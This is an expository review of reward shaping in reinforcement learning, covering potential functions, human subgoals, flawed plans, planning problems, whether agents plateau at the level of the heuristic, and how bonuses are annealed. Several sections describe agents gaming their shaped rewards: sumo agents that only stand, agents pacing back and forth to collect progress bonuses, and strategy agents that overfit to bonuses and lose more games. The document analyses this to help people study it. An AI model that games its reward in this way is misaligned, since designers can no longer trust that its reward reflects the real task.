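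Shaping also made training more dangerous. With the larger view, 53 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, 29 per cent under the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58, 43 and 19 per cent. The cause is the jump in potential on stepping into lava, described earlier. Lowering the potential of cells next to lava made almost no difference to learning. It cannot penalize the fatal step, because the potential after that step must be zero, and it also lowers the potential of the opening.

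The progress bonus used the same straight-line distances as one of the potentials, yet no agent learned either task in any of its 20 runs. The agents went back and forth until time ran out, collecting about 11 in bonuses per episode. With discounting, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells is worth about 2, roughly as much as going to the goal. The form of the bonus therefore mattered more here than the accuracy of the heuristic.

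But when agents already learn easily, shaping helps little and can do harm, even with an accurate potential in the correct form. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, all ten unshaped runs learned, while three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Agents also learned more slowly with the straight-line potential than without shaping in this condition, by 0.12 (p = 0.002).

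The researchers suspected that some runs failed to learn because an agent earns a small reward for standing still when potentials are negative. With discounting, this reward gives the agent no advantage over the course of a whole episode, but PPO learns from shorter stretches. They therefore added 1 to the potential of every state except those that end an episode, so that standing still usually brought a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned. The cause remains unknown, but it may be that an agent with a small view and no memory cannot predict a value that depends on its position on the full map.

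### Subgoals chosen by people

The shortest-path potential required a full map of the obstacles, and anyone with that map could compute the route without training an agent. People more often know a few places or events that a solution should include. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) tested whether that knowledge is enough to speed up learning.

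Ten people, half of them computer science graduate students, each marked two subgoals on the maps of two navigation tasks. In one task the agent had to get through four rooms connected by hallways, and in the other it had to push a ball around obstacles to a target, as in pinball. For a third task, in which a robot arm picks up a box and carries it to a target, five people without a computer science background wrote instructions as if they were teaching a child. All five gave the same two subgoals, which were to get into position to grasp the box and then to grasp it.

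The potential was a constant η times the number of subgoals the agent had reached in order. Okudo and Yamada compared this method with no shaping, with the same method using random subgoals, and with a naive version that used the human-provided subgoals but set the potential to η only while the agent was in a subgoal state.

| Task and target | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive version |
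|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent needs at most 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: episodes until the agent needs at most 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: training epochs until 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

People's subgoals reduced the training needed by about a third in all three tasks, but only the pinball reduction was statistically significant. In the four rooms, the test compared all four methods together, and the naive version's results varied by hundreds of episodes, which may have hidden a difference of 18 episodes. The robot result is less certain because it rests on few runs.

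In the two navigation tasks, random subgoals worked almost as well as those people had chosen. The researchers estimate that about 65 per cent of randomly chosen states in the four rooms task lay on an optimal route, and about 20 per cent in pinball, so a random subgoal was often useful. In the robot arm task, none of the random subgoals lay on an optimal route, and they slowed learning. People's advice helped most in the robot arm task, where good subgoals were hard to find by chance and where people agreed with each other completely.

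The naive version used the same advice and did far worse in the four rooms. It rewards the agent for entering a subgoal and takes the reward back when the agent leaves, even if the agent is moving towards the goal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is like starting with value estimates that are higher for the subgoal than for any state beyond it. Basing the potential on the number of subgoals reached avoids this because the potential stays high after the agent leaves a subgoal.

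The size of the bonus also mattered. Okudo and Yamada tried several values of η, and the best was a hundredth of the goal reward in both navigation tasks. In the four-rooms task, an η as large as the goal reward could make learning worse. The episode counts in the table leave out the training runs spent on this search, so a designer who had to tune η from scratch might not save any episodes on a single task.

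### Plans with missing, useless and misordered steps

People's advice is often wrong as well as incomplete. In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) built potentials from step-by-step plans with deliberate errors. They trained Q-learning agents for up to 500,000 steps, with ten runs per method.

In a small game modelled on Mario, the agent needs two keys from the lower level to open a door on the upper one. The plan used for shaping left out one key and a tube leading down. It included going down a ladder that breaks after one use, which would have left the agent stranded. Agents shaped with this plan still learned slightly faster than unshaped agents, but the game was small enough for unshaped agents to solve too.

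A larger household task required the agent to unlock two doors and recharge before reaching the goal. The plan had the right steps in the right order but did not specify which key opened which door. By the end of training, only 40 per cent of the unshaped runs reliably solved the task, while shaped agents solved it consistently.

Müller and colleagues then added ten useless steps to the start of this plan. Agents with a conventional potential, which rose by the same amount for each completed step, never succeeded. Agents with a potential that grew by a constant factor for each completed step learned to ignore the useless steps.

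The difference comes from what happens after the agent completes a step. It receives a positive shaping reward, but each further move without progress costs it (1 − γ) times the current potential. If the potential rises evenly, this cost grows with every completed step while the reward for the next one shrinks. The number of moves the agent can make before the losses cancel the gain is

n = log_γ(old potential / new potential) − 1

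With γ at 0.99, the agent has about 68 moves to find the next step of a plan after completing the second, but only about 8 after the eleventh and 4 after the twentieth. If it takes longer, an inexperienced agent learns that making progress leads to a loss. Müller and colleagues instead made the potential 32 times larger at each step, which allows about 344 moves every time. They also correctly predicted that a multiplier of 1/γ (about 1.01 here) or less would fail.

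The hardest task was a simplified Minecraft, in which the agent had to make a series of tools to harvest grass. The plan called for collecting four pieces of wood before making anything, but the agent could carry only one at a time. No agent succeeded without shaping. With the evenly rising potential, one run succeeded near the end of training, but unreliably. With the exponential potential, all ten runs solved the task reliably after about 150,000 steps. The potential depends on the latest plan step the agent has reached, so an agent can skip an impossible instruction and still earn a reward for a later one.

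In the household and Minecraft tasks, where shaping made the largest difference, the plans still included every kind of achievement the task required. Their mistakes were in order, repetition and detail, which an agent can correct by trial and error. None of the experiments tested a plan that left out an essential step in a task too large for agents to learn without shaping.

The exponential potential may also be hard to use outside tasks of this size. In a ten-step plan with a multiplier of 32, the potential after the first step is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the goal reward. An agent that keeps a table of values can act on this because it only has to find the higher entry. A neural network would probably not register such a small difference.

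### Problems too large to list

In small grid tasks, designers know the whole solution when they choose the bonus, and agents without shaping can often find the goal by chance. Classical planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or routing packages, are harder for both the designer and the agent. They have too many states to list, and one potential function has to work for hundreds of problems.

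Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, used potentials that a program derives from the rules of each problem. The program estimates the remaining distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo earlier results. In all eight types of problem, with at least one of the two potentials tested, shaped agents reached the goal more often over 50,000 training steps than agents without shaping. In package delivery, shaped agents reached it about 500 times on average, compared with 93 without shaping. In the blocks problems, the better potential raised the count from 362 to 621.

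Unlike most game-playing agents, these agents knew the rules, so they could calculate the shaping reward for each possible move before making it. A model-free agent can calculate the reward only after making the move.

Faster training did not always produce a better solver. The researchers used the learned values to guide a search on 250 new package-delivery problems. Agents trained without shaping solved none, and those trained with the better potential solved 80 on average. But the same search solved 243 when guided by the original distance estimate, with no learning. In the blocks problems, training improved on the estimate, raising the number solved from 126 to 187 with one potential and from 87 to 104 with the other.

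Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*. They trained PPO on nine types of problem from a 2023 planning competition, using nine training signals. Agents solved 40.4 per cent of problems with a reward given only at the end, and 41.6 per cent with potential-based shaping. Shaping helped most with blocks, where the share of problems solved rose from 63 to 70 per cent, but it often led to longer solutions. Several other dense rewards did worse than the reward given only at the end, including one based on relative improvement, with which agents solved 28.1 per cent of problems.

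The two studies used different baselines. Shuhailo and colleagues gave agents a terminal reward equal to the number of goal conditions that held in the final state, so an agent that put nine of ten blocks in place scored higher than one that placed two. Gehring and colleagues' unshaped agents received the same reward at every step until they met all the conditions. Partial credit already provides much of the information that a potential would, which leaves less for shaping to add. The learning algorithms also differed, so the baselines may not explain the whole gap.

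An accurate heuristic can also fail to help when learning is hard for other reasons. Wong and Campajola (2026, *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*) trained PPO to act as a broker who trades to manage the risk from client orders. This game has a known mathematical solution, so they could use the exact optimal value function as the potential, the ideal choice in theory. Across five training runs, shaping changed the average payoff by +1.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14.

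The broker already received a reward at every step, so exploration was not the main problem. When the researchers trained the network directly on the correct actions, it could represent the optimal strategy. But PPO's value estimates did not reliably rank the better of two similar trades higher. Each episode had 5,000 decisions, and client orders fluctuated at random, so the effect of a single trade on the payoff may have been too small for PPO to detect, even with a perfect shaping potential.

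## Does performance stall at the level of the human heuristic?

Performance sometimes stalls at the level of the human heuristic. In several experiments, agents that kept a shaping reward throughout training plateaued, while agents that switched to the task reward kept improving. In other experiments, agents with a permanent shaping reward outperformed the heuristic behind it. The outcome depends on what the shaping reward is given for, how large it is compared with the task reward, and the learning algorithm.

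### A slower route that pays more

A one-time bonus can make a longer route more attractive, as in the earlier example of a goal 10 steps away by one route and 20 by another. Suppose now that the long route earns three bonuses of 0.2, at steps 5, 10 and 15, and the short one still earns none. With γ at 0.99, and this time counting a discount for every step including the first, the routes are worth

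short route: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

long route: 0.99²⁰ + w × 0.2 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵) = 0.818 + 0.543w

The long route earns more shaped reward than the short route whenever the shaping weight w exceeds about 0.16. At w = 1 it earns 1.361, one and a half times as much as the short route. An agent that learns perfectly will therefore settle on the long route, and more training will not change this, because no other behaviour earns more shaped reward. Its task reward stays at 0.818, about 90 per cent of the most it could have earned.

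Lowering w below 0.16 makes the short route better, but the agent still has to find it, and by then it may have almost stopped exploring. If the short route differs from its usual one in four choices, and the agent picks the unfamiliar action 1 per cent of the time at each, it will complete the short route once in 100 million episodes. At 10 per cent, it would do so once in 10,000. So an agent can stay on its plateau even after the designer has removed the bonus that caused it.

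This is a low ceiling because the agent does the task, but less well than it could. Small changes to the example produce two other results that people often describe in the same words. If the agent could collect a bonus repeatedly, it might circle like the bicycle and never reach the goal, pursuing the bonus instead of the win. If both routes took 20 steps, the bonuses would only decide which one the agent used. That fixed style would not hurt performance until something blocked the preferred route.

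### Lux: a ceiling that rose when the reward changed

The most detailed evidence for a low ceiling on performance comes from Lux, a strategy game in which two teams gather fuel and build cities on a grid. Cities burn fuel during night turns, and a city that runs out disappears with all its tiles. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao et al., 2023) used PPO and self-play to train a single network to control all of a team's units.

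They used three rewards. The first was dense, meaning that the agent received it throughout the game: 0.5 for each new unit, 0.01 for each research point, and further amounts for fuel and new city tiles. The second came only at the end of the game and was the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser, so a win by nine tiles earned 3. The third was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

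Chen and colleagues tried five training procedures on 12-by-12 maps and tested the agents against Toad Brigade, the program that had won a public Lux competition.

| Rewards, in order of use | Win rate against Toad Brigade |
|---|---|
| Win-or-lose only | about 0% |
| Dense only | about 50% |
| Dense, then win-or-lose | about 70% |
| Dense, then margin | 85% |
| Dense, then margin, then win-or-lose | above 90% |

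The agents trained on the dense reward alone had stopped improving at a 50 per cent win rate. When the researchers switched to the margin reward, the win rate rose quickly to 70 per cent and then further. The network could evidently play better than it had learned to with the dense reward.

The margin reward is also a heuristic, and it too limited performance. Suppose a team can either secure a win by one tile or take a gamble with an even chance of winning by 25 tiles or losing by one. The margin reward favors the gamble, which earns (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average, while the safe win earns 1. Under the win-or-lose reward, the safe win still earns 1, but the gamble earns 0 on average.

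After the first phase, Chen and colleagues changed the reward and also raised the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 1, along with a related PPO setting that controls how far back credit for a result extends. At 0.99, a bonus 200 turns away keeps only 13 per cent of its value, so an agent has good reason to build now rather than save. The fully trained agents protected trees, which regrow, and they stored fuel until about turn 240. Later they cut everything down to build as many tiles as possible before the end. Some of this saving may have come from the higher discount factor.

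The dense reward also had an obvious gap, since it encouraged building city tiles but its listed terms include no penalty for losing them and no bonus for winning. Workers in the first phase built more tiles than they could fuel and then lost whole cities at night. Subtracting lost tiles might have raised the level at which performance stalled. The last comparison, from 85 to above 90 per cent, is the least affected by these problems because γ stayed at 1 and only the final reward changed. That gain is real but much smaller than the gap between 50 and 90 per cent.

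The 50 per cent result is against one strong opponent, so it is not an absolute measure of the human heuristic's level. Chen and colleagues also did not test a hand-written program that followed the same rules of thumb.

### Sumo wrestlers that only stood

An older experiment gives a clearer case of agents pursuing the bonus. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies to compete in sumo wrestling, penalty shoot-outs and two other games. A sumo win earned 1,000, and a loss or a draw earned −1,000. A body that can't yet stand will almost never win, so they added a reward at every step for basic skills. In humanoid sumo, this was 5 for each step spent upright, minus the distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts.

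For one set of agents, the researchers reduced this reward to zero early in training, over the first 500 iterations in sumo and 1,000 in the shoot-out. Another set kept it throughout, along with the reward for the game's result. The two sets played each other 800 times at each point of comparison, and the agents with the annealed reward won by a clear margin. The sumo wrestlers that kept the dense reward had learned only to stand and move to the centre. In the shoot-out, defenders that kept it learned to stay upright but not to defend. Kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with annealing stopped them easily.

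The size of the standing bonus explains much of the wrestlers' behaviour. Bansal and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.995, so collecting the bonus of 5 per step for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, the same as an immediate win. The table shows a simplified match that ends at step 100 if someone attacks and otherwise ends in a draw after 500 steps. It omits the smaller reward terms.

| | With the standing bonus | With the result only |
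|---|---|---|
| Stand until the draw | 836 | −82 |
| Attack and win | 1,003 | 609 |
| Attack and lose | −215 | −609 |
| Chance of winning needed to justify an attack | 86% | 43% |

Attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and a novice wrestler's attacks rarely succeed that often. Standing still is therefore the best policy it can find, so it never gets the practice it needs to reach that rate. With a standing bonus of 0.5 instead of 5, the required success rate would fall to about 48 per cent.

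So the result may be due more to this bonus than to dense rewards in general. Bansal and colleagues took the terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights. They also found the dense reward crucial at the start of training, because agents without it could not explore well enough to learn from the match outcome.

The kicker's case differs from the wrestlers'. Its behaviour was aimed at scoring, and carrying the ball does sometimes score. But carrying the ball is a poor method, and the dense reward encouraged it by giving the kicker a bonus for staying close to the ball and moving it towards the goal.

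### Similar bonuses, different win rates

A designer who watches only the total reward can miss this kind of failure. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents to play a small real-time strategy game against CoacAI, the winner of the game's 2020 competition. Each agent earned 10 for a win and lost 10 for a defeat. It also earned 1 for each worker, resource harvested and valid attack order, 0.2 for each building and 4 for each combat unit. These bonuses stayed in place for all 300 million training steps.

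Across four runs with different random seeds, agents usually ended with similar shaped returns, which include the bonuses, but their returns from wins and losses could differ drastically. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes overfit to the shaped reward. They also compared two ways of controlling the units. One method earned much higher shaped returns by building more barracks and combat units and harvesting better, but its win-loss record was about the same as the other's.

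This is unsurprising given the reward sizes. Turning a defeat into a win is worth 20, the same as five combat units. Discounting makes winning count for even less, because with γ at 0.99 a win 300 steps ahead is worth about 0.5, half as much as harvesting one resource now.

Part of the gap may arise because winning depends on crossing a threshold. Two agents with nearly equal armies can have very different records against the same opponent if only one army is large enough to beat it. Training against a single opponent makes such jumps more likely. The experiment shows that shaped return was a poor guide to winning, but Huang and colleagues did not train agents with an annealed or purely sparse reward for comparison, so it does not establish whether the bonuses held the agents back.

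After training against four different programs with the bonuses still in place, their best agent won 91 per cent of its games against a pool of 13 opponents on the one map it had learned. The reward resembled the one used to train OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play at the video game Dota 2. The researchers chose which runs to evaluate by wins and losses and ignored the shaped return.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* automates this precaution with a check that flags a run if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes. The check is a rule of thumb that raises false alarms in some environments, and it needs a task with a clear success signal.

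### Why a robot left the box alone

Researchers often cite a robotics result from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) as evidence that sparse rewards beat shaped ones. The team trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up and place a box. The sparse reward was 0 when the object was within a set distance of the target and −1 at every other step.

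Hindsight experience replay (HER) learns from failed attempts. If the arm pushes the box to the wrong place, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with that place as the target, so that it counts as a success. With HER and the sparse reward, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly.

The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with several versions of a reward based on the object's distance from the target. Every version failed on every task, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances did not help, and neither did adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object.

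One cause they propose is that the reward depends on distance at every step, while success depends only on whether the object ends up close enough. They also suspect that punishing bad moves discourages exploration, and in some runs the arm did learn not to touch the box.

An example shows how that can happen with the best of their distance rewards, minus the squared distance to the target. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and an arm that cannot aim yet knocks it 10 cm in a random direction. Some pushes bring the box closer, but the average squared distance rises from 400 to 500 cm². Pushing the box therefore lowers the arm's reward on average, wherever the target is. Under the sparse reward, a bad push usually makes no difference, because the arm would have received −1 anyway.

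This experiment shows less than its reputation suggests. The distance reward replaced the task reward, so the agents were learning a heuristic policy, the policy that results from training on the shaping reward alone. Without HER, the sparse reward also failed on all three tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple shaping that uses no special knowledge of the task, and note that successful work on hard manipulation problems had used more complicated rewards.

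*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the better reward depended on the algorithm. It compared sparse and dense rewards, with and without HER, on a wider set of tasks for a robot arm and a robot hand, with five runs each. HER still worked best with the sparse reward, but on the arm tasks it could now learn from the dense one too. Without HER, agents typically found the dense reward easier to learn from.

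Plappert and colleagues think the value function is part of the reason. With a dense reward it has to reproduce a complicated function of distances and angles, whereas with a sparse reward it only has to separate states that lead to success from states that don't.

*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) also found that a dense reward was harmful when given from the start. An agent in a three-dimensional game world had to reach the right object among four. The dense reward added 5 for coming near the right object and subtracted 5 for coming near a wrong one. Agents that had it from the first episode succeeded less often than agents that began with the sparse reward and switched to the dense one later, which succeeded 92 to 100 per cent of the time. On a harder level, the agents that started with the dense reward never solved the task, while two of the sparse-to-dense schedules reached success rates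 of 78 and 57 per cent.

The penalty may have taught inexperienced agents to avoid objects altogether, much as the robot arm learned to leave the box alone. But a third schedule also scored zero on the harder level, so starting with a sparse reward was not enough, and timing mattered too.

### When the bonus fixes a style of play

Plappert and colleagues also suggest that a dense reward biases the agent towards one strategy. A robot hand might do best to grasp an object properly before rotating it, but a reward for reducing the remaining angle to the target favours rotating it straight away.

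Sometimes designers want this effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which agents could not learn well from wins and losses alone. The dense reward combined damage dealt, damage received and a bonus for winning, and users could change the weights to make the agent more or less aggressive. The same source states that a policy that beats another always earns more of this reward on average. If changing the weights changes how the best agent fights, that cannot be true for every choice of weights unless all the resulting styles win equally often.

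Drone racing shows how a fixed style can hurt performance. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares the usual dense reward, given for progress towards the next gate, with a sparse one, given only at gates and at the end of a lap. Under the sparse reward, a drone gets 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. Both rewards also include small penalties, such as one for crashing.

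They first trained each drone alone and tested it in simulation. A run counted as a success if the drone completed three laps.

| Track | Progress reward: success, lap time | Gate reward: success, lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
| Complex track | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

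On the open tracks, the progress reward produced faster drones. On the tracks where obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, the drones trained with the progress reward never finished a run. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the gate. But the drone earns back the lost reward as it approaches the gate, so the best policy is probably still to fly round the obstacle. The reward seems to have kept the drones from discovering this, just as the straight-line potential failed to guide agents to the gap in the lava.

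However, drones trained on the gate reward against an opponent beat drones trained alone on the progress reward in 50 of 50 simulated races on the figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the complex track, both without obstacles. They also learned tactics. One drone blocked its rival by flying wide into a gate. On the complex track they reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed, when they no longer had any reason to take risks. A progress reward would not encourage this change in speed, because it is the same whether or not the opponent is still racing.

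The drone racing study by Pasumarti and colleagues is the closest recent parallel to the Lux and sumo experiments, but its headline races changed both the reward and the presence of an opponent during training. When drones trained alone, the progress reward gave faster laps. When drones with each reward trained against opponents, and the progress reward included an extra term for overtaking, the drones with the gate reward won 66 per cent of races on the open figure of eight. Pasumarti and colleagues call the gate reward sparse, but a bonus at every gate is a subgoal bonus, so their results compare two kinds of shaping. The gate reward leaves the drone much freer to choose its path between gates.

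Agents can also fall into a narrow style without shaping. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in earlier work on this strategy game, the agent trained without shaping became too aggressive and easy to exploit.

### Agents that outplayed their heuristic

Indian Rummy allows a more direct test, because programs that play by the heuristic alone already exist. Players draw and discard cards until one of them can arrange all 13 into valid runs and sets. Cards that do not fit count against the player as "deadwood", up to 130 points. One of these programs, MinScore, plays to keep this total as low as possible. *IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) used the negative of the same total, divided by 130, as its shaping potential and kept the shaping throughout training.

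The human heuristic helped the agent a little and did not cap its play. After training against two versions of MinScore, the agent beat them in 67 and 68 per cent of games. It also won between 54 and 57 per cent of games against three stronger programs that search for the quickest way to complete a hand, none of which it had played during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 5,000 games. An agent trained without shaping also had a winning record against every program, but its win rates were up to 4.9 percentage points lower.

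The agent also had another source of knowledge, because Mohan trained it to imitate the strongest search program before reinforcement learning began. An agent that skipped this step learned more slowly but finished at a comparable level, scoring 52 per cent against that program. The comparisons without shaping and without imitation rest on one run each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

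The form of the bonus probably explains why the agent did not stall. Its potential lies between −1 and 0, so the shaping rewards over a game cannot add up to more than 1, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. The agent therefore cannot keep accumulating reward from hands with little deadwood the way a sumo wrestler could by standing. Mohan leaves out the factor γ and does not reset the potential to zero at the end, so the policy invariance theorem does not strictly apply. The agent is left with a slight preference for losing with less deadwood, which hardly conflicts with trying to win.

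A dense reward can also speed up learning without changing final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn crystals to a target orientation for X-ray measurements. One reward scored the direction and size of each turn, and the other gave −1 per step and +100 at the target. Over five runs, agents with the second reward learned more slowly but caught up by the end of training. For simulated robots, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) describes heuristic policies as usually better than those trained on a sparse task reward alone, but limited wherever the heuristic doesn't match the task.

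### Plateaus without any bonuses

Performance can plateau without a shaping bonus, so a plateau alone does not show that a bonus caused it. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a language model learned to answer questions by searching for information, and it was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its performance climbed, levelled off at around step 2,000 and stayed below that of a smaller published model. The paper's explanation is that this reward gives the model too little guidance, with no information about when to search again or how to improve a weak query, so training improves the search habits the model already has and then stalls.

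Removing a dense reward can hurt performance for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) trained an agent with a reward for each step that simplified an equation. When the agent was rewarded only for the outcome, its accuracy on test equations was substantially lower over three runs. The comparison has a flaw similar to the one in Lux, because the researchers also switched off a training curriculum. Training on the sparse reward was also so slow that they had to limit each step to one second.

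In Lux itself, the lowest plateau of the five, at about 0 per cent, belonged to the agents that never received a bonus.

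## How are bonuses reduced during training?

Most designers multiply the shaping reward by a weight that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a set number of training steps. Others drop the bonus all at once when a phase of training ends, or lower the weight as the agent gets better at the task. Removing the bonuses too early may leave the agent with nothing to learn from, but if they stay too long, it may have stopped exploring by the time they are gone.

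### The linear schedule

One common version blends the two rewards:

r_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × R

Here s_t is the shaping reward at step t of an episode. R is the task reward, which arrives only on the last step, so the second term is zero before then. The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 at the annealing horizon, a number of training steps that the designer chooses. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, credit the formula to the sumo study by Bansal and colleagues.

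Another version, common in Overcooked, leaves the task reward at full strength and shrinks only the bonus:

r_t = R + α × s_t

The two formulas can favour different behaviour at the same α. Suppose a win in a strategy game is worth 50 and a loss 0. A cautious builder collects 30 in bonuses per game and wins 40 per cent of the time, while an attacker collects 10 and wins 70 per cent. Without discounting, their average rewards per game are:

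| Point in the schedule | α | Blend: builder | Blend: attacker | Added bonus: builder | Added bonus: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 35 | 40 |
| Horizon | 0 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

Under the blend, attacking becomes the better policy when α drops below 0.43, 57 per cent of the way to the horizon. With the added bonus, it becomes the better policy when α drops below 0.75, a quarter of the way there. If the horizon is 10 million steps, the blend leaves the agent 4.3 million steps to change its style before the bonuses end, and the added bonus leaves it 7.5 million.

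The difference arises because the blend also scales down the task reward. Only the ratio of the bonus weight to the task weight affects which policy is best, and that ratio is α/(1 − α) in the blend but α with an added bonus. The blend reaches the added bonus's starting ratio only halfway through its schedule, so a horizon that suits one formula may not suit the other.

Holding back the task reward can help when it includes penalties. Pommerman is a version of the video game Bomberman, played here by two teams of two. Players use bombs to clear walls and kill opponents, and beginners often blow themselves up. Huynh and colleagues point out that holding back the task reward early on let their agent practise with bombs without being punished for these accidents. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes training a simulated two-legged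 walker with a penalty for failure whose weight started at 0.01 and rose close to 1 over a million updates. The penalty dominated early learning when its weight was fixed at 1, but with the rising weight, the reward for moving forward shaped the walker's behaviour from early on.

### Curves, phases and triggers

Yang reduced the bonus weight along a cosine curve instead of a straight line when training an agent to place capacitors on a chip. A quarter of the way through the decay, the weight is still 0.85, compared with 0.75 on a straight line. It falls to 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.15 after three quarters. Yang wanted the bonus to guide the agent strongly while it explored, then end gradually.

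Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, end the bonuses at a set generation, their term for one round of collecting experience and updating the agents. They train simulated animals with four, six or eight legs to compete, and in some versions the shape of the legs evolves too. The animals first spend about 100 rounds learning to move quickly in the right direction without wasting energy. Without this warm-up, the eight-legged spider could learn to jump over its opponent instead of confronting it. The contests then use the blended reward with the weight

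α = max((T − t)/T, 0)

where t is the current generation and T the one at which the bonuses end. With T at 1,000, the weight is 0.75 at generation 250 and stays at 0 from generation 1,000 onwards. In a race to the line behind the opponent, training also stops at 1,000, so the agents never train on the result alone. In sumo it continues to 2,000, so they spend half the run without bonuses.

Training in phases switches rewards at a set point instead of reducing the bonus gradually. In Lux, for example, training switched from a dense reward to a reward for the final margin. The designer then needs a rule for when to switch. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) tests several such rules on simulated robots, although its second phase adds reward terms instead of removing them. The robots first learn the task, with any shaping it needs, and then also learn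 to avoid jerky or wasteful movements.

One rule switches to the second phase when the task reward passes a threshold. In a fish-swimming task, the reward never got that high, so the second phase never began. Another rule switches when the learning curve flattens. It fits a line to recent average rewards and requires the slope to stay below 0.001 for ten checks in a row. The average must also exceed 1.5 times the reward of a random policy, because the curve is also flat before learning starts.

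In Pommerman, Huynh and colleagues made the weight depend on performance:

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of opponents who die per game, from 0 to 2. The function tanh rises quickly from 0 and then levels off just below 1, so the weight falls from 1 when x is 0 to 0.46 when x is 0.5, 0.17 when x is 1 and 0.02 when x is 2.

Unlike a fixed schedule, this one can raise the weight again. The agent trained against three hand-written programs in turn, moving to the next when it won 55 per cent of its games. The first program stood still, the second moved around and dodged bombs, and the third also placed bombs at random. When the agent met the second program, its performance fell and the weight rose, so it was again rewarded for exploring the map and placing bombs. It completed all three phases. A comparison agent with a linear schedule also beat the first program after about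 5 million steps but got stuck on the second. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned linear schedule might have worked, and they compared only one agent of each kind.

The trigger has a weakness, because x includes deaths the agent didn't cause. When opponents blow themselves up, the weight falls even if the agent has learned nothing, and the third program's random bombs make such accidents likely. After these three phases, the researchers removed the exploration bonus and trained the agents in self-play for 200 million steps, with the game result as the only reward.

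### How long the bonuses last

Annealing horizons differ widely, even within the same game.

| System | Schedule | When the bonuses end |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked agents of 2019, self-play | Linear | 2.5 million steps in four kitchens, 3.5 million in the fifth |
| Overcooked agents of 2019, training with a model of a human player | Linear | 1 to 6 million steps, depending on the kitchen |
| Overcooked agents of 2019, training in groups of three | Linear | 3 to 7 million steps, or 38 to 88% of the run |
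| Overcooked teamwork benchmark of 2026, partner agents | Linear | 15 million steps, half the run |
| Overcooked teamwork benchmark of 2026, learning agents | Linear | 60 million steps, the whole run |
| Sumo wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues | Gradual | 500 iterations |
| *CompetEvo*, race | Linear | 1,000 generations, or about 50 million steps; the whole run |
| *CompetEvo*, sumo | Linear | 1,000 generations, half the run |
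| Pommerman agent | Performance-based | Before 200 million steps of self-play |
| Yang's capacitor placement | Cosine | 200 epochs, the whole run |

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the learning agents a horizon of 60 million steps in its list of settings, but 15 million in the accompanying text.

The schedule for reducing bonuses matters because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also falls during the run. With a horizon of 60 million steps, the bonus weight reaches 0.1 when 90 per cent of the run is over. By then the learning rate is 3 per cent of its peak, so the agent can hardly adjust to the task reward. The partner agents lose their bonuses halfway through their run, when the learning rate is still 54 per cent of its peak. In Overcooked the late finish may do little harm,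 since the bonuses mostly reward steps that every soup requires. In a game where the bonuses reward a weaker strategy, it could leave the agent stuck with that strategy.

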